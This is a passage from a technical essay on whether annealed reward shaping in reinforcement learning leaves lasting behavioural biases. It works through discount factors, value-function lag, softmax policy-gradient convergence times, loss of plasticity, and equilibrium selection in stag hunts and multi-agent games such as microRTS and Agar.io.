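The first premise can fail in practice, for example because the weight never reaches zero. If T is 1,000 and training stops at iteration 900, a is still 0.1, and a point of shaping counts for a ninth of a point of outcome. A designer might also leave a floor of 0.01 under the weight. With the opponent's policy held fixed, the bound above then limits the loss from the bonus to about 20 points out of 2000, so the wrestler can't become much worse at winning. But among styles that win equally often, the bonus would still favour the more upright one. The resulting wrestler would look just like one with a lasting bias, although it was only responding to its current reward.

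A reward that people call sparse can still include other bonuses, such as the +500 for a standing defender in the penalty-shootout game. The entropy bonus is easier to miss. It is a common addition to PPO that rewards the agent for keeping its choices somewhat random, and Wang and colleagues gave it a coefficient of 0.1 in their grid-world tasks. If runs with and without shaping both use this bonus, it doesn't by itself make them differ, but neither group is trained purely to win.

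The draw penalty in sumo is a borderline case. Suppose a cautious plan always draws, while a wild attack wins 30% of the time and loses the rest. A draw scores −1000, so the attack is better, with an average score of −400. If a draw scored 0, the cautious plan would be better. Anyone who thinks a draw should score higher than a loss would have to count the penalty as shaping that was never removed.

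The discount factor is easy to overlook because it isn't a reward term. Frequent shaping rewards make it possible to learn with a short horizon, and a designer might pick γ = 0.98 for the shaping phase and never change it. Suppose a quick attack wins 60% of bouts after 50 steps and loses the rest, while a patient plan wins 90% after 200 steps. The table gives the average discounted outcome for each.

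| | Win rate | γ = 0.995 | γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick attack | 60% | 156 | 73 |
| Patient plan | 90% | 294 | 14 |

With a discount factor of 0.98, the agent should prefer the plan that loses four times as often. Annealing has removed all of the shaping reward, but the discount factor chosen for the shaped phase still determines which policy is optimal.

Devlin and Kudenko stress that the γ in the potential-based shaping formula must equal the learner's discount factor. If a designer gives a learner with γ = 0.995 the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the reward at each step includes an extra 0.005 × Φ(s′). With a potential of 100 at the centre of the ring, the learner gets an extra half point for every step it spends there, a small version of the per-step bonus that the formula is meant to prevent.

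Finally, the reward may be correct while the learner's estimates are out of date. PPO usually trains a value function alongside the policy, and it judges an action partly by

r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

that is, by the reward for the step plus the change in estimated value. Suppose shaping has just ended and V still includes the points that the wrestler used to earn by standing. If V is too high by an amount E(s), the formula contains an extra γ·E(s′) − E(s). This is potential-based shaping, with the error as the potential. Getting up continues to earn credit for a while, even though the standing bonus is gone.

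A gradual schedule keeps this error small. The standing bonus is worth up to 1000 points at full weight, so with T = 500 its contribution falls by about 2 points per iteration. A value function that lags by ten iterations would be roughly 20 points too high when shaping ends, compared with up to 1000 after an abrupt cut-off. Pham and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the credit for any one action is at most proportional to the largest error in V. The error in credit disappears once V catches up, but the policy updates made before then remain.

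Behboudian and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the two rewards separate. Their agent estimates values from the original reward throughout training and stores the expert's advice in a separate value function. The advice affects only which action the agent picks, and its weight declines to zero. On the four-square grid, this agent found the optimal policy even with the bad expert. Annealed self-play agents in the style of Bansal and colleagues do not separate the rewards this way.

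### The same optimum by a different path

Even if the final reward is exactly right, invariance concerns only which policies are optimal, not which policy the learner reaches. This limit applies to potential-based shaping as much as to any other kind. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates are higher by the potential. For a broad class of policies, the two agents behave identically. The proof covers methods that learn a value for each action, with a potential that stays fixed. For those methods, potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the initial value estimates, so whether it has a lasting effect depends on whether the influence of those estimates eventually disappears.

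Devlin and Kudenko showed that the equivalence no longer holds when the potential changes during training, because no starting point can account for the later changes. They argue that for a single agent that meets the standard conditions for convergence, the difference is temporary and affects only exploration. With several agents, the difference may persist, since different exploration can lead them to a different joint policy. In the coordination game that Grześ analyses, for example, one equilibrium leads to a reward of 10 and another to a reward of 9. Correctly applied potential-based shaping preserves both equilibria, and the theorem holds whichever one the agents learn.

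Learning can also go wrong when a method is designed to preserve the equilibria. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) proves that in deterministic games, a replacement reward leaves the equilibria unchanged if it ranks all courses of play in the same order as the original reward. Abboud and Gal then trained agents to navigate around one another on a grid, using a learned reward designed to meet this condition. When the agents explored too little, their behaviour oscillated and the learned reward reinforced poor cycles. More exploration made learning more stable. The learned reward stayed on throughout, so this is evidence about permanent rather than annealed shaping.

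## Whether a learner unlearns habits formed under shaping

The second premise of the argument against lasting bias is that a learner reaches a solution of its current reward from any starting point. The simplest test is a game with only one learner. If the wrestler trains against an opponent whose policy is frozen, the best policy is fixed, and a habit left over from shaping can survive only if the wrestler's own learning fails to remove it.

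### Learners that forget where they started

The premise is strongest for methods that keep a table of values. In value iteration, each sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so after n sweeps

remaining error ≤ γⁿ × initial error

With γ = 0.99, an initial error of 10 falls below 0.01 once 0.99ⁿ is less than 1/1000, which takes about 690 full sweeps. This holds whether the error came from shaping or a random guess. The policy usually recovers before the values do. If the best action leads by at least 1 point in every state, errors of up to 0.5 can't change the choice, and the error reaches that level in about 300 sweeps. With the sumo discount factor of 0.995, the same reduction takes twice as long. If the standing bonus left an error of 1000 points, it would fall below 1 point after about 1,380 sweeps.

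Q-learning is another table method, but unlike value iteration, it learns from experience and doesn't need to be given the rules of the game. It stores an estimate for each action in each state, and after each try it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If each try moves it a tenth of the way, the original estimate has 0.5% of its weight left after 50 tries. A standard theorem guarantees that Q-learning finds the correct values from any starting estimates, provided that it tries every action in every state infinitely often and its steps shrink at a suitable rate.

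Whether an agent unlearns a habit depends largely on whether it keeps trying every action. Suppose lunging is really worth 300 points and waiting 250, but shaping has left an estimate of 100 for lunging. A wrestler that always picks the action with the highest estimate will always wait and never find out that the 100 is wrong. An estimate that is too high gets corrected, because the wrestler acts on it and gets fewer points than it estimated. For such a learner, a shaping penalty can therefore leave a longer-lasting bias than a shaping bonus. The penalty for distance from the centre, for example, lowers the estimates for moves away from the centre, so the wrestler avoids them and doesn't correct those estimates. If the wrestler sometimes acts at random, both kinds of error eventually disappear.

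### How a habit persists in a policy

A policy-gradient method learns about an action mainly by taking it, so the stronger a habit is, the longer the method needs to undo it. The simplest example has one state and two actions, lunging and waiting, with lunging worth 1 point more. The policy lunges with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

where θ is the only parameter. (This is the two-action case of a softmax policy, which turns any set of scores into probabilities.) The average reward is p plus a constant, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p). With exact gradients, training therefore moves θ at the rate

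dθ/dt = p(1 − p)

Here t is training time, meaning the number of updates multiplied by the step size. A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the probability itself grows at the rate

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

When p is small, this rate is tiny for two reasons. The policy rarely lunges, so lunging contributes little to the gradient, and a change in θ hardly moves a probability that is close to zero. Integrating 1/(p²(1 − p)²) from the starting probability p₀ to one half gives the time needed to get there:

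T = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

| Probability of lunging when shaping ends | Training time until it reaches one half |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 |
| 0.000001 | about 1,000,000 |

With a step size of 0.1, the 1,013 units in the third row correspond to about 10,000 updates. If each action has its own parameter, both parameters change, which halves all of these times but keeps their ratios the same. So two wrestlers with the same reward and learning method can need very different amounts of training, depending on how thoroughly shaping discouraged the lunge.

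Shaping can also delay learning without discouraging the best action. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) give an example with three actions whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% is close to optimal after 100 updates, but one that starts with 1%, 5% and 94% spends more than 7,000 updates near the second-best action. Each action's update is proportional to its probability, so the second-best action's probability grows faster at first. Once that action dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9, and the best action is only about 0.1 better than average. A shaping reward that made a decent move slightly more common than the best one could have the same effect.

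These calculations use exact gradients. A real learner estimates the gradient from the actions it samples, and at p = 0.001 a batch of 100 decisions contains no lunge about 90% of the time.

### What an entropy bonus changes

If PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards random choices, has a weight of τ, the rate for θ in the two-action example becomes

dθ/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − τθ)

When lunging is rare, θ is negative, so the last factor is greater than 1 and speeds up learning. At p = 0.001, θ is about −6.9. A weight of 0.2 makes learning 2.4 times as fast at the start and cuts the time for p to reach one half from 1,013 to about 470. A weight of 0.01 speeds up the start by only 7%.

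The entropy bonus helps more if it is already active during shaping, because it keeps the habit from becoming extreme. Suppose the shaped reward makes waiting worth 1 point more than lunging. Without the bonus, the probability of lunging keeps falling throughout shaping. With a bonus weight of 0.2, it levels off at about 0.7%. If the bonus stays on after shaping ends, the probability then takes about 90 units to reach one half.

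The drawback of the entropy bonus is that the policy never fully commits to the better action. With a weight of 0.2 it eventually lunges 99.3% of the time, and with a weight of 1 only 73%. Mei, Xiao and colleagues suggest training with the bonus first and then turning it off. They prove that in a one-state problem with exact gradients, a long enough first phase removes the dependence on the starting policy. Designers who anneal the shaping reward might therefore benefit from keeping the entropy bonus for a while after shaping ends.

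### Slow escape and true traps

In the two-action example, the wrestler never gets stuck. The slope is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so each update makes lunging a little more likely. At a true local optimum, by contrast, every small change makes the policy worse. Suppose a wrestler's policy is a single number, its approach speed, and it wins 60% of bouts at a slow walk, 90% at a run, and 30% at speeds in between. If shaping taught it to walk slowly, approaching slightly faster makes it lose more often, so exact gradient training will never get it to run.

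A small change to the policy can distinguish the two cases. Raising the probability of lunging from 0.001 to 0.002 halves the remaining time, to about 511 units. Making the slow walker slightly faster has no lasting effect, because training slows it down again. The change would have to be large enough to get it past the bad speeds.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient does not get permanently stuck on a suboptimal policy in a problem with finitely many states, if the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every state, the gradients are exact, and training episodes can start in any state. A humanoid wrestler meets none of these conditions, because it uses a neural network, estimates gradients from sampled actions, and always starts a bout near its usual position. The paper includes an example in which some states never occur in training and the learner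 settles on a policy that is wrong in those states.

Even where the theorem applies, the wait can be absurdly long. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems in which the number of updates is at least

(1/η) × |S|^(2^(c/(1 − γ)))

where η is the step size, |S| is the number of states and c is a positive constant. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks, which is 200 in sumo. This happens with exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy. It is a worst case, and nothing suggests that sumo is as bad. Still, a guarantee of eventual convergence says little about what the policy will look like when training stops.

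Depending on the update rule, sampling can also make a learner stick permanently with an action it would otherwise have slowly abandoned. *Small steps no more* (2025) studies the ordinary softmax rule in a one-state problem where the learner sees only the reward of the action it takes. It proves that the learner still ends up with the best action with probability 1, for any constant step size, as long as no two actions have the same average reward. The updates shrink as the policy becomes more certain, so the learner never commits quickly enough to stop exploring.

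Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, found the opposite for the natural policy gradient, a faster method. With sampled actions and positive rewards, it has a positive probability of settling on a worse action forever, because it raises an action's score each time it takes that action, even if a better one exists. Suppose the better action gives a reward of 1 and the worse one 0.5, the step size is 1, and shaping has left the better action with a probability of 0.001. Each time the learner picks the worse action, the probability of the better one falls by about 40%, so the chance that it will ever try the better action again is about 0.25%.

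Researchers often describe PPO as a practical relative of the natural policy gradient, so this result is a reason for caution about PPO. But PPO usually scores an action by how much better it did than expected, which removes most of the reinforcement for repeating a mediocre action. It also limits how much each update changes the policy, which slows commitment to any one action. The theorem therefore doesn't show that PPO would get stuck in the same way.

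### Letting the bonus fade with experience

The usual annealing schedule depends only on the clock. With T = 500, every shaping reward is gone at iteration 500, even for an action that the agent has hardly tried. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, analysed a method called UCBVI-Shaped, in which the bonus shrinks with the number of visits instead. For action a in state s, the bonus is roughly

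Ṽ / √N(s, a)

where Ṽ is the designer's rough guess at the value of the states that the action leads to, and N(s, a) is how often the agent has taken that action there. A bonus of 10 after one visit is 1 after a hundred visits and 0.1 after ten thousand. If shaping draws the agent into a dead end, the bonus for going there wears off while the untried alternatives keep theirs. This gives the agent a reason to keep trying neglected actions, which is what the Q-learning theorem requires.

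UCBVI-Shaped also avoids habits by computing each new policy without starting from the old one. In each round it estimates the effects of actions from all its past experience, adds the bonuses and computes the policy by value iteration. Gupta and colleagues prove that the agent's total shortfall compared with optimal play grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, so with a hundred times as many episodes, the average shortfall per episode is about ten times smaller.

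The proof assumes that the designer's guess, Ṽ, is reasonably good. The method uses Ṽ both to set the bonus and to cap its value estimates at βṼ, where β allows for error in the guess. The cap doesn't fade with visits. If a state is worth 100 and the cap is 60, the estimate stays too low however often the agent visits. So even after a visit-based bonus fades, another part of the same shaping can leave a permanent error.

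In a gridworld test with misleading shaping, Gupta and colleagues compared UCBVI-Shaped with an agent that received the shaping as a permanent addition to its reward. The permanently shaped agent got stuck, while UCBVI-Shaped reached the goal. This shows that letting misleading shaping fade helps, but the comparison didn't include a bonus annealed by training iteration, so it doesn't show that fading by visit count is better. A humanoid wrestler also couldn't use exact counts, since it almost never meets the same state twice. When the researchers replaced the counts with a neural network's estimate of how unfamiliar a state was, learning in their mazes was considerably slower.

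Another option is to learn the shaping weight. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the policy learns from the combined reward while a second learning process adjusts the weight to improve the true reward. In one test, a cart had to balance a pole for up to 200 steps, and a harmful shaping reward took away 0.1 points whenever the pole moved closer to upright. Agents that received this reward in full throughout training kept performing poorly. With continuous actions and a learned weight that started at 1, two of the three versions of the method reached about 180 steps, close to PPO without shaping, and the third reached about 130.

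These agents recovered from harmful early training, but not through the true reward alone. The learned weights also became negative, which turned the penalty for straightening the pole into a bonus. In a second test, new agents that used the learned weights from the beginning learned faster and better than the agents that had started with the harmful weight. The harmful start evidently hurt learning, but the agents that began with good weights also had more time to benefit from them, so the experiment can't show whether the harmful start left a lasting bias or only caused a delay.

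### Habits in a strategy game

In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on a more complicated game, microRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which players harvest resources, build units and attack each other. The agents received +10 for a win and −10 for a loss, plus permanent shaping rewards that included 1 point for each resource harvested and 4 for each combat unit. Ignoring other shaping and discounting, an agent that harvests 25 resources and loses gets 15 points, while one that harvests 3 and wins gets 13.

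In training, agents across four seeds usually earned similar shaped returns, but their win/loss returns could differ drastically. Agents using one method of issuing commands also harvested more, built more units and earned a much higher shaped return than agents using another, but their win/loss returns were about the same. The best agent still won 91% of its evaluation games against scripted and search-based programs, so shaping didn't prevent strong play.

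The agents trained against scripted programs, mainly the winner of the 2020 microRTS competition. The study is therefore relevant to a single learner in a fixed environment, but the shaping continued throughout training. The study shows that a high shaped score is a poor guide to winning ability. If a designer had annealed the shaping in these runs, some agents would have had much more to unlearn than others with similar shaped scores.

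Huang's action-guidance method comes closer to testing whether habits formed under shaping remain. It trains a helper on the shaped reward and a main agent only on the sparse reward. The helper chooses 95% of the actions at first, and after a set period its share falls steadily to zero. Both agents learn from the same games, with a correction for how likely each would have been to choose the actions taken. Most of the main agent's early experience therefore comes from a helper trained on the shaped reward.

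In one task, the sparse reward was 1 point for each combat unit produced. Agents trained on the shaped reward harvested all the resources before they started producing units, probably because harvesting was an easier way to earn points. Huang then compared two schedules for the guided agents:

| Schedule | Helper at full share | Helper fades out over | Typical behaviour of the main agent |
|---|---|---|---|
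| Short | 0.8 million steps | 1 million steps | Harvests and produces units at the same time |
| Long | 2 million steps | 7 million steps | Harvests everything first |

Both rows refer to runs that skipped updates from batches with no reward. With the short schedule, performance dipped as the main agent began to depart from the helper's routine, then recovered. With the long schedule, the main agent kept the routine, although it had never been rewarded for harvesting. Huang suggests that longer guidance makes the sparse reward easier to find but also "inflicts more bias on how the task should be accomplished".

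This is the most direct sign of a surviving habit in these experiments, and it supports the idea that an agent's experience can bias it even when its reward doesn't. It doesn't prove that the bias lasts, because it is unclear from the paper how long the agents trained after the guidance ended. It is also uncertain how much the habit hurt performance. Agents trained permanently on the shaped reward scored 9.57 on average and those with the short schedule scored 9.48, so harvesting first delayed the units without clearly reducing their number. Agents with the long schedule averaged only 6.96, but their runs varied widely and a few failed badly, which may be unrelated to the habit.

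In a harder task, the sparse reward was the result of the match. The short schedule failed, averaging −0.05 on a scale from −1 to +1, while the long one averaged 0.52 and agents trained on the shaped reward averaged 0.08. The successful guided agents almost always learned to attack early with their workers. Their opponent was a program that acted at random with a preference for attacking and harvesting. An early attack beats such an opponent efficiently, but it might be a bad habit against a competent one. Together, the two tasks suggest that guidance can be too short for the agent to learn to win or too long for it to find its own way of playing.

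### Early training and loss of plasticity

A neural network may also be slow to unlearn a habit because it has become worse at learning in general, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three possible contributors: units that stop responding, weights that grow too large, and internal features that become too similar. A related problem is primacy bias, in which an agent overfits to its earliest experience. The usual explanation is that many methods store past experience and train on it repeatedly, so the oldest data gets the most use. PPO discards each batch after a few passes, so this explanation doesn't apply directly to the wrestlers, though their networks could still lose plasticity in other ways.

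In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) measured plasticity in three simulated movement tasks by testing, at intervals during training, how well the current network could learn small random changes to its own outputs in a fixed number of steps. Plasticity loss was greatest early in training. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps improved the final results on the two harder tasks but not on the easiest one. In the most difficult settings, which had a lot of noise, failure came mainly from unstable value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity.

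These experiments kept the reward fixed throughout, so they show that early training can interfere with later learning, but not that a behaviour persists after its reward is removed. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that plasticity matters even more when the environment changes suddenly, because the agent has to update before it is clear which old parameters or data are worth keeping. The end of shaping raises a similar problem, although it changes the reward rather than the environment.

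A loss of plasticity would not by itself be a bias from shaping, because a wrestler trained for equally long on another reward might lose just as much. *AltNet* (2025) notes that the precise cause of plasticity loss is unknown and that researchers often use performance as a stand-in for plasticity, which makes it hard to tell a rigid network from one with a persistent habit. One could teach both groups of wrestlers a new skill unrelated to the old shaping reward. If the shaped wrestlers are slower to learn that too, their networks have probably lost plasticity. If they are slow only to give up the centre of the ring, a habit is the better explanation.

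Resetting the networks when shaping ends would remove both problems, but the wrestler would also forget how to stand. Methods that store past experience can relearn such skills from it, but PPO does not store any, so a wrestler trained with it would fall over again and have only the sparse reward to learn from.

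## How temporary shaping selects among several equilibria

The third premise of the argument against lasting bias is that all solutions of the final reward are equivalent. With one learner, this assumption is harmless because all optimal policies earn the highest possible return, even though they may look different. But in a game, two equilibria can give the players very different returns. If shaping determines which equilibrium the players reach, two groups of runs can be fully trained on the same final reward and still end with different returns.

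The standard example is the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. The table gives one hunter's points.

| | Partner chooses stag | Partner chooses hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

Both players choosing stag is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to hare would get 3 instead of 4. Both choosing hare is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched to stag would get 0 instead of 3. If the partner chooses stag with probability q, stag yields an average reward of 4q and hare yields 3, so stag is the better reply only if q is above 0.75.

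Two untrained learners that start at q = 0.5 get an average of 2 points from stag and 3 from hare, so both shift towards hare. Each shift makes stag less rewarding for the other learner, and they end up hunting hare for 3 points each.

### A bonus that outlives itself

Now suppose the designer adds a bonus of b points for choosing stag. Stag is then the better reply if 4q + b is more than 3, or

q > (3 − b) / 4

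With b = 2, the threshold is 0.25. Learners that start at q = 0.5 are above it, so they shift towards stag. As the bonus fades, the threshold rises back to 0.75. If q passes 0.75 before the bonus is gone, it stays above the threshold, and the learners keep choosing stag without the bonus.

The schedule matters a great deal near the boundary. Let both hunters choose stag with the same probability p and learn by the one-parameter policy gradient from the previous section:

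dp/dt = p²(1 − p)² × (4p + b − 3)

If the bonus falls linearly from 2 to 0 over 7 units of training time, p climbs to about 0.73, just short of the 0.75 threshold, and the hunters eventually return to hare. If the bonus takes 8 units to fall, p passes the threshold while the bonus is still worth more than half a point, and the hunters settle on stag, even though the final reward is the same in both cases.

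Across many runs, shaping would change how often each equilibrium occurs. Suppose that in each run both hunters start at the same p, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A quarter of runs end at stag without a bonus, compared with about three quarters when a bonus of 2 is held for long enough before it fades. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting that difference would take about 12 runs per group.

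A bonus can also do harm. If p starts at 0.9, unshaped hunters learn to hunt stag. A temporary bonus of 2 for hare raises its reward to 5, which is more than stag ever gives. If the designer removes the bonus after p has dropped below 0.75, the hunters still settle on hare, and each earns one point less per hunt than they would from hunting stag together.

More training on the game's own reward doesn't repair this. When the partner chooses stag 1% of the time, stag averages 0.04 points and hare 3, so every update makes stag even rarer. The wrestler that had learned not to lunge was better off, because each update moved it slowly in the right direction. The hunters don't improve this way because each already plays the best reply to the other. Potential-based shaping doesn't rule out this outcome either, since Lu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover which equilibrium the learners reach.

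The same problem complicates the test for proxy residue, which was to prevent the old behaviour and see whether the agent does better. If a designer forces one hunter to choose stag, its score drops from 3 to 0 and the hare habit looks justified. The designer has to force both hunters to choose stag to find that each could score 4. Hare hunting here is certainly a lasting bias, and it lowers both hunters' scores, but it probably isn't proxy residue. The hunters choose hare because it is now their best reply to each other, and they would do so even if they no longer valued what the bonus rewarded.

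### Hysteresis in people and in learning algorithms

Hysteresis is a system's failure to return to its earlier state after a setting is changed and then restored. Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, produced it in the laboratory with human players. Each member of a group chose high or low effort, and high effort paid off only if everyone chose it, much like a group stag hunt. When the cost of effort had fallen to 0.5 from a higher level, 13% of groups played high effort. Romero then lowered the cost further and raised it back to 0.5, at which point 69% did. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the increase, because 85% of groups played high effort in a second treatment where the cost started low and rose to 0.5.

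*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018) gives an example with learning algorithms. Two players each choose a first or a second action and score only if their choices match. Each cell below lists player 1's points, then player 2's.

| | Player 2: first | Player 2: second |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: first | 10, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: second | 0, 0 | 5, 4 |

Each player also has a temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses. At zero, the player always takes the action with the higher average payoff, and at a very high temperature it ignores payoffs. Player 2's temperature stays at 2, while player 1's goes up and comes back down. The starting values and the final 0.997 come from the paper, and the other numbers follow from its equations.

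| Stage | Player 1's temperature | Player 1 chooses first | Player 2 chooses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5% | 14% |
| Only one equilibrium remains | just above 1.5 | 98% | 72% |
| Temperature restored | 1 | 99.7% | 73% |

At a temperature of 1, the players can settle near either matching outcome. Above about 1.5, the equilibrium near "both second" no longer exists, so players who were there move to the other one and stay there when the temperature is lowered again. Player 1's average score rises from about 4.2 to 7.3, and player 2's falls from about 3.3 to 1.5. The total is higher, but player 2 would have been better off if the temperature had never been raised.

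Raising and lowering temperatures can't select every equilibrium. Yang and colleagues prove that in two-player coordination games of this kind, if both players lose more by deviating unilaterally from one equilibrium than from the other, the method can move play toward that equilibrium but not away from it. In the stag hunt above, a hunter loses 1 point by deviating unilaterally from stag and 3 by deviating from hare, so a period of random play can move the hunters from stag to hare but not back.

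Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, simulated this in a stag hunt. The agents began near joint stag (payoff 3), explored more for a while, then stopped exploring and ended at joint hare (payoff 1.5). Leonardos and Piliouras also proved that temporary exploration can permanently change payoffs by any factor M. In some games it leaves every player at least M times better off, and in others at least M times worse off, even if only one player explores.

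Temporary exploration can also remove the effect of where a run started. In a larger coordination problem with ten actions per player, Leonardos and Piliouras started runs from a hundred different points. Before exploration, the runs had settled at different local optima. After both players had explored heavily and stopped, all the runs reached the same optimum, which happened to be the best one. In a game where the two players prefer different equilibria, the outcome depended on the timing of exploration, and changing only player 2's schedule led to a different equilibrium.

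### Is temperature a kind of shaping?

In one sense it is. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that their learners follow the same path as learners without any exploration that receive

payoff + T × entropy

where T is the temperature and entropy measures how random the policy is. Lowering T to zero is thus a case of annealing a reward term to zero, and the theorem about unlimited gains and losses applies to it.

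But this reward term depends on the policy, because it gives a bonus of −T·ln(p) for an action chosen with probability p. At T = 1, that is 4.6 points for an action chosen 1% of the time and 0.1 for one chosen 90% of the time. The bonus always favours rare actions, so a designer can't use it to single out stag. A shaping reward adds the same 2 points for stag however common stag has become, and it can steer the hunters to either equilibrium. The temperature results therefore show that a temporary reward term can have a permanent effect, but they can't be used to predict which equilibrium a particular shaping reward will favour.

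They also qualify the earlier advice to keep PPO's entropy bonus for a while after shaping ends. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, an entropy weight above about 0.28 leaves no equilibrium near stag. A designer who used shaping to reach stag and then kept a weight of 0.3 would therefore lose that equilibrium. With a weight of 0.2, the hunters would still choose stag 99% of the time.

### Training on altered rewards first

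The most direct evidence from larger games comes from a method that uses altered rewards on purpose. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, start by proving how rarely ordinary policy gradient finds stag. If the two players' starting probabilities are independent and uniformly random, the chance is at most

1 − (threshold)²

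With a threshold of 0.75, the chance of reaching stag is at most 44%. If a lone stag hunter loses 100 points, two hare hunters get 1 each and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises to 0.99 and the chance falls to at most 2%. PPO rarely reached stag in tests with penalties from 5 to 100 points. Agents built on language models also seem to favor hare. In the repeated stag hunt of *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), 90% of ordinary training runs settled on it.

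Tang and colleagues then replace all four payoffs with random numbers between −1 and 1, train on the altered game, and try the resulting policies in the original one. They prove that N such runs include the stag equilibrium with probability at least

1 − 0.6^N

which is 92% for five runs and 99.4% for ten. The bound is the same however risky the original stag hunt is, because the original payoffs play no part in the training. It applies to the whole set of runs. Any single run is only guaranteed a 40% chance.

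In larger games, the altered rewards cover the same events but change how many points each is worth. Tang and colleagues train a pair of policies on each altered reward, pick the pair that scores best in the original game, and train it further on the original reward. Before this last stage, they freeze the policy and update only the value function for a while to avoid outdated value estimates.

One of their games, Monster-Hunt, takes place on a 5-by-5 grid. Two agents earn 5 points each if they catch a monster together, an agent that meets it alone loses 2, and an apple is worth 2. Reward randomization consistently found a strategy that scored much higher than those found by six alternatives, including ordinary training, shared rewards and several exploration methods. Under some altered rewards, the agents had learned to walk to one square and wait there for the monster. After further training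 on the original reward, they still cooperated but did so more effectively, meeting first and then going after the monster together.

The clearest result is from a two-player version of the online game Agar.io, in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two players can trap prey together, but the larger may eat its partner instead. In the harder variant, the game rewards a player for anything it eats and doesn't penalise lost mass. The most successful altered reward gave players nothing for eating their partner.

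| Training | Average reward | Joint catches | Attacks on partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward only | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Altered reward only | 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Altered reward, then original | 8.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The pairs in the first and last rows finish training on the same reward, yet one never hunts together and the other does so regularly. Eating the partner became more common once it was rewarded again, but mostly as an exchange in which the players took turns giving up part of their mass. The ordinary method trained as many policies in parallel as reward randomization did, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the difference.

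This is close to the comparison that the definition of lasting bias calls for, and the bias is beneficial. Its implications for annealed shaping are limited because Tang and colleagues switched rewards abruptly and kept only the best candidate. Because of that selection, the results don't show what a typical altered reward leaves behind. They also ran only three seeds per experiment, though a difference between 0 and 2 joint catches is large compared with the spread they report.

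*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) tested annealed shaping in simulations of countries negotiating emission cuts. Early in training, each country's reward was mostly the average of all countries' payoffs. The weight on this average then fell to zero and stayed there for the last third of training. In the stag hunt, full sharing would lower the threshold from 0.75 to 0.375, enough for learners starting at 0.5 to reach stag. In the climate simulations, several such schedules did not significantly improve the final reward over training without sharing.

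Heitzig and colleagues suspect that the learning algorithm explains their null result. Even in a simple game with two countries, it stopped about halfway between the payoffs without negotiation and the best possible ones, although the best outcome was an equilibrium. A learner that doesn't settle at any equilibrium can't be expected to stay at the one that shaping selected, so the result is weak evidence about learners that do settle.

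### How much depends on the learner

A temporary bonus works on the hunters because they follow the gradient. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) makes the much weaker assumption that players are no-regret learners, meaning that in the long run they do about as well on average as the best fixed strategy would have done in hindsight. If the total budget for bonuses is fixed, however large, no payment scheme can guarantee that all such learners reach the better equilibrium. The proof constructs players that collect the bonuses and then play the worse equilibrium in all but a limited number of rounds.

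It is enough for the total payment to keep growing, even if the average payment per round shrinks to zero. The main payment in the simplest scheme is insurance that compensates a player for choosing the target action when the other doesn't. In the stag hunt, paying a lone stag hunter 3.1 would make stag the better choice whatever the partner does. Unlike an annealed bonus, this offer stays open, but it pays nothing once both players hunt stag.

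Whether further training can remove a selected equilibrium also depends on the learner. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies players that hold beliefs about each other's policies, test them against what they observe, and draw new beliefs when a test fails. A player also occasionally explores by drawing a new belief when the old one passed, but does so less often the higher its payoff. If exploration depends on payoff in the same way for every player, then as exploration and testing errors become rare, the players spend nearly all their time at approximate equilibria that maximise the worst-off player's payoff. In a stag hunt, such a rule would favour stag wherever the players began.

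For these learners, the starting point eventually stops mattering, so any effect that earlier shaping had on it would also stop mattering. But the result holds in the limit of very rare exploration, so the players may take a very long time to leave a bad equilibrium. PPO has no comparable mechanism for making a large, deliberate change of strategy when play is going badly.

### Why zero-sum games are different

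The stag hunt is partly cooperative. The third premise is much stronger in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because all equilibria give a player the same average score. A player can also use its policy from one equilibrium against an opponent's policy from another without lowering that score.

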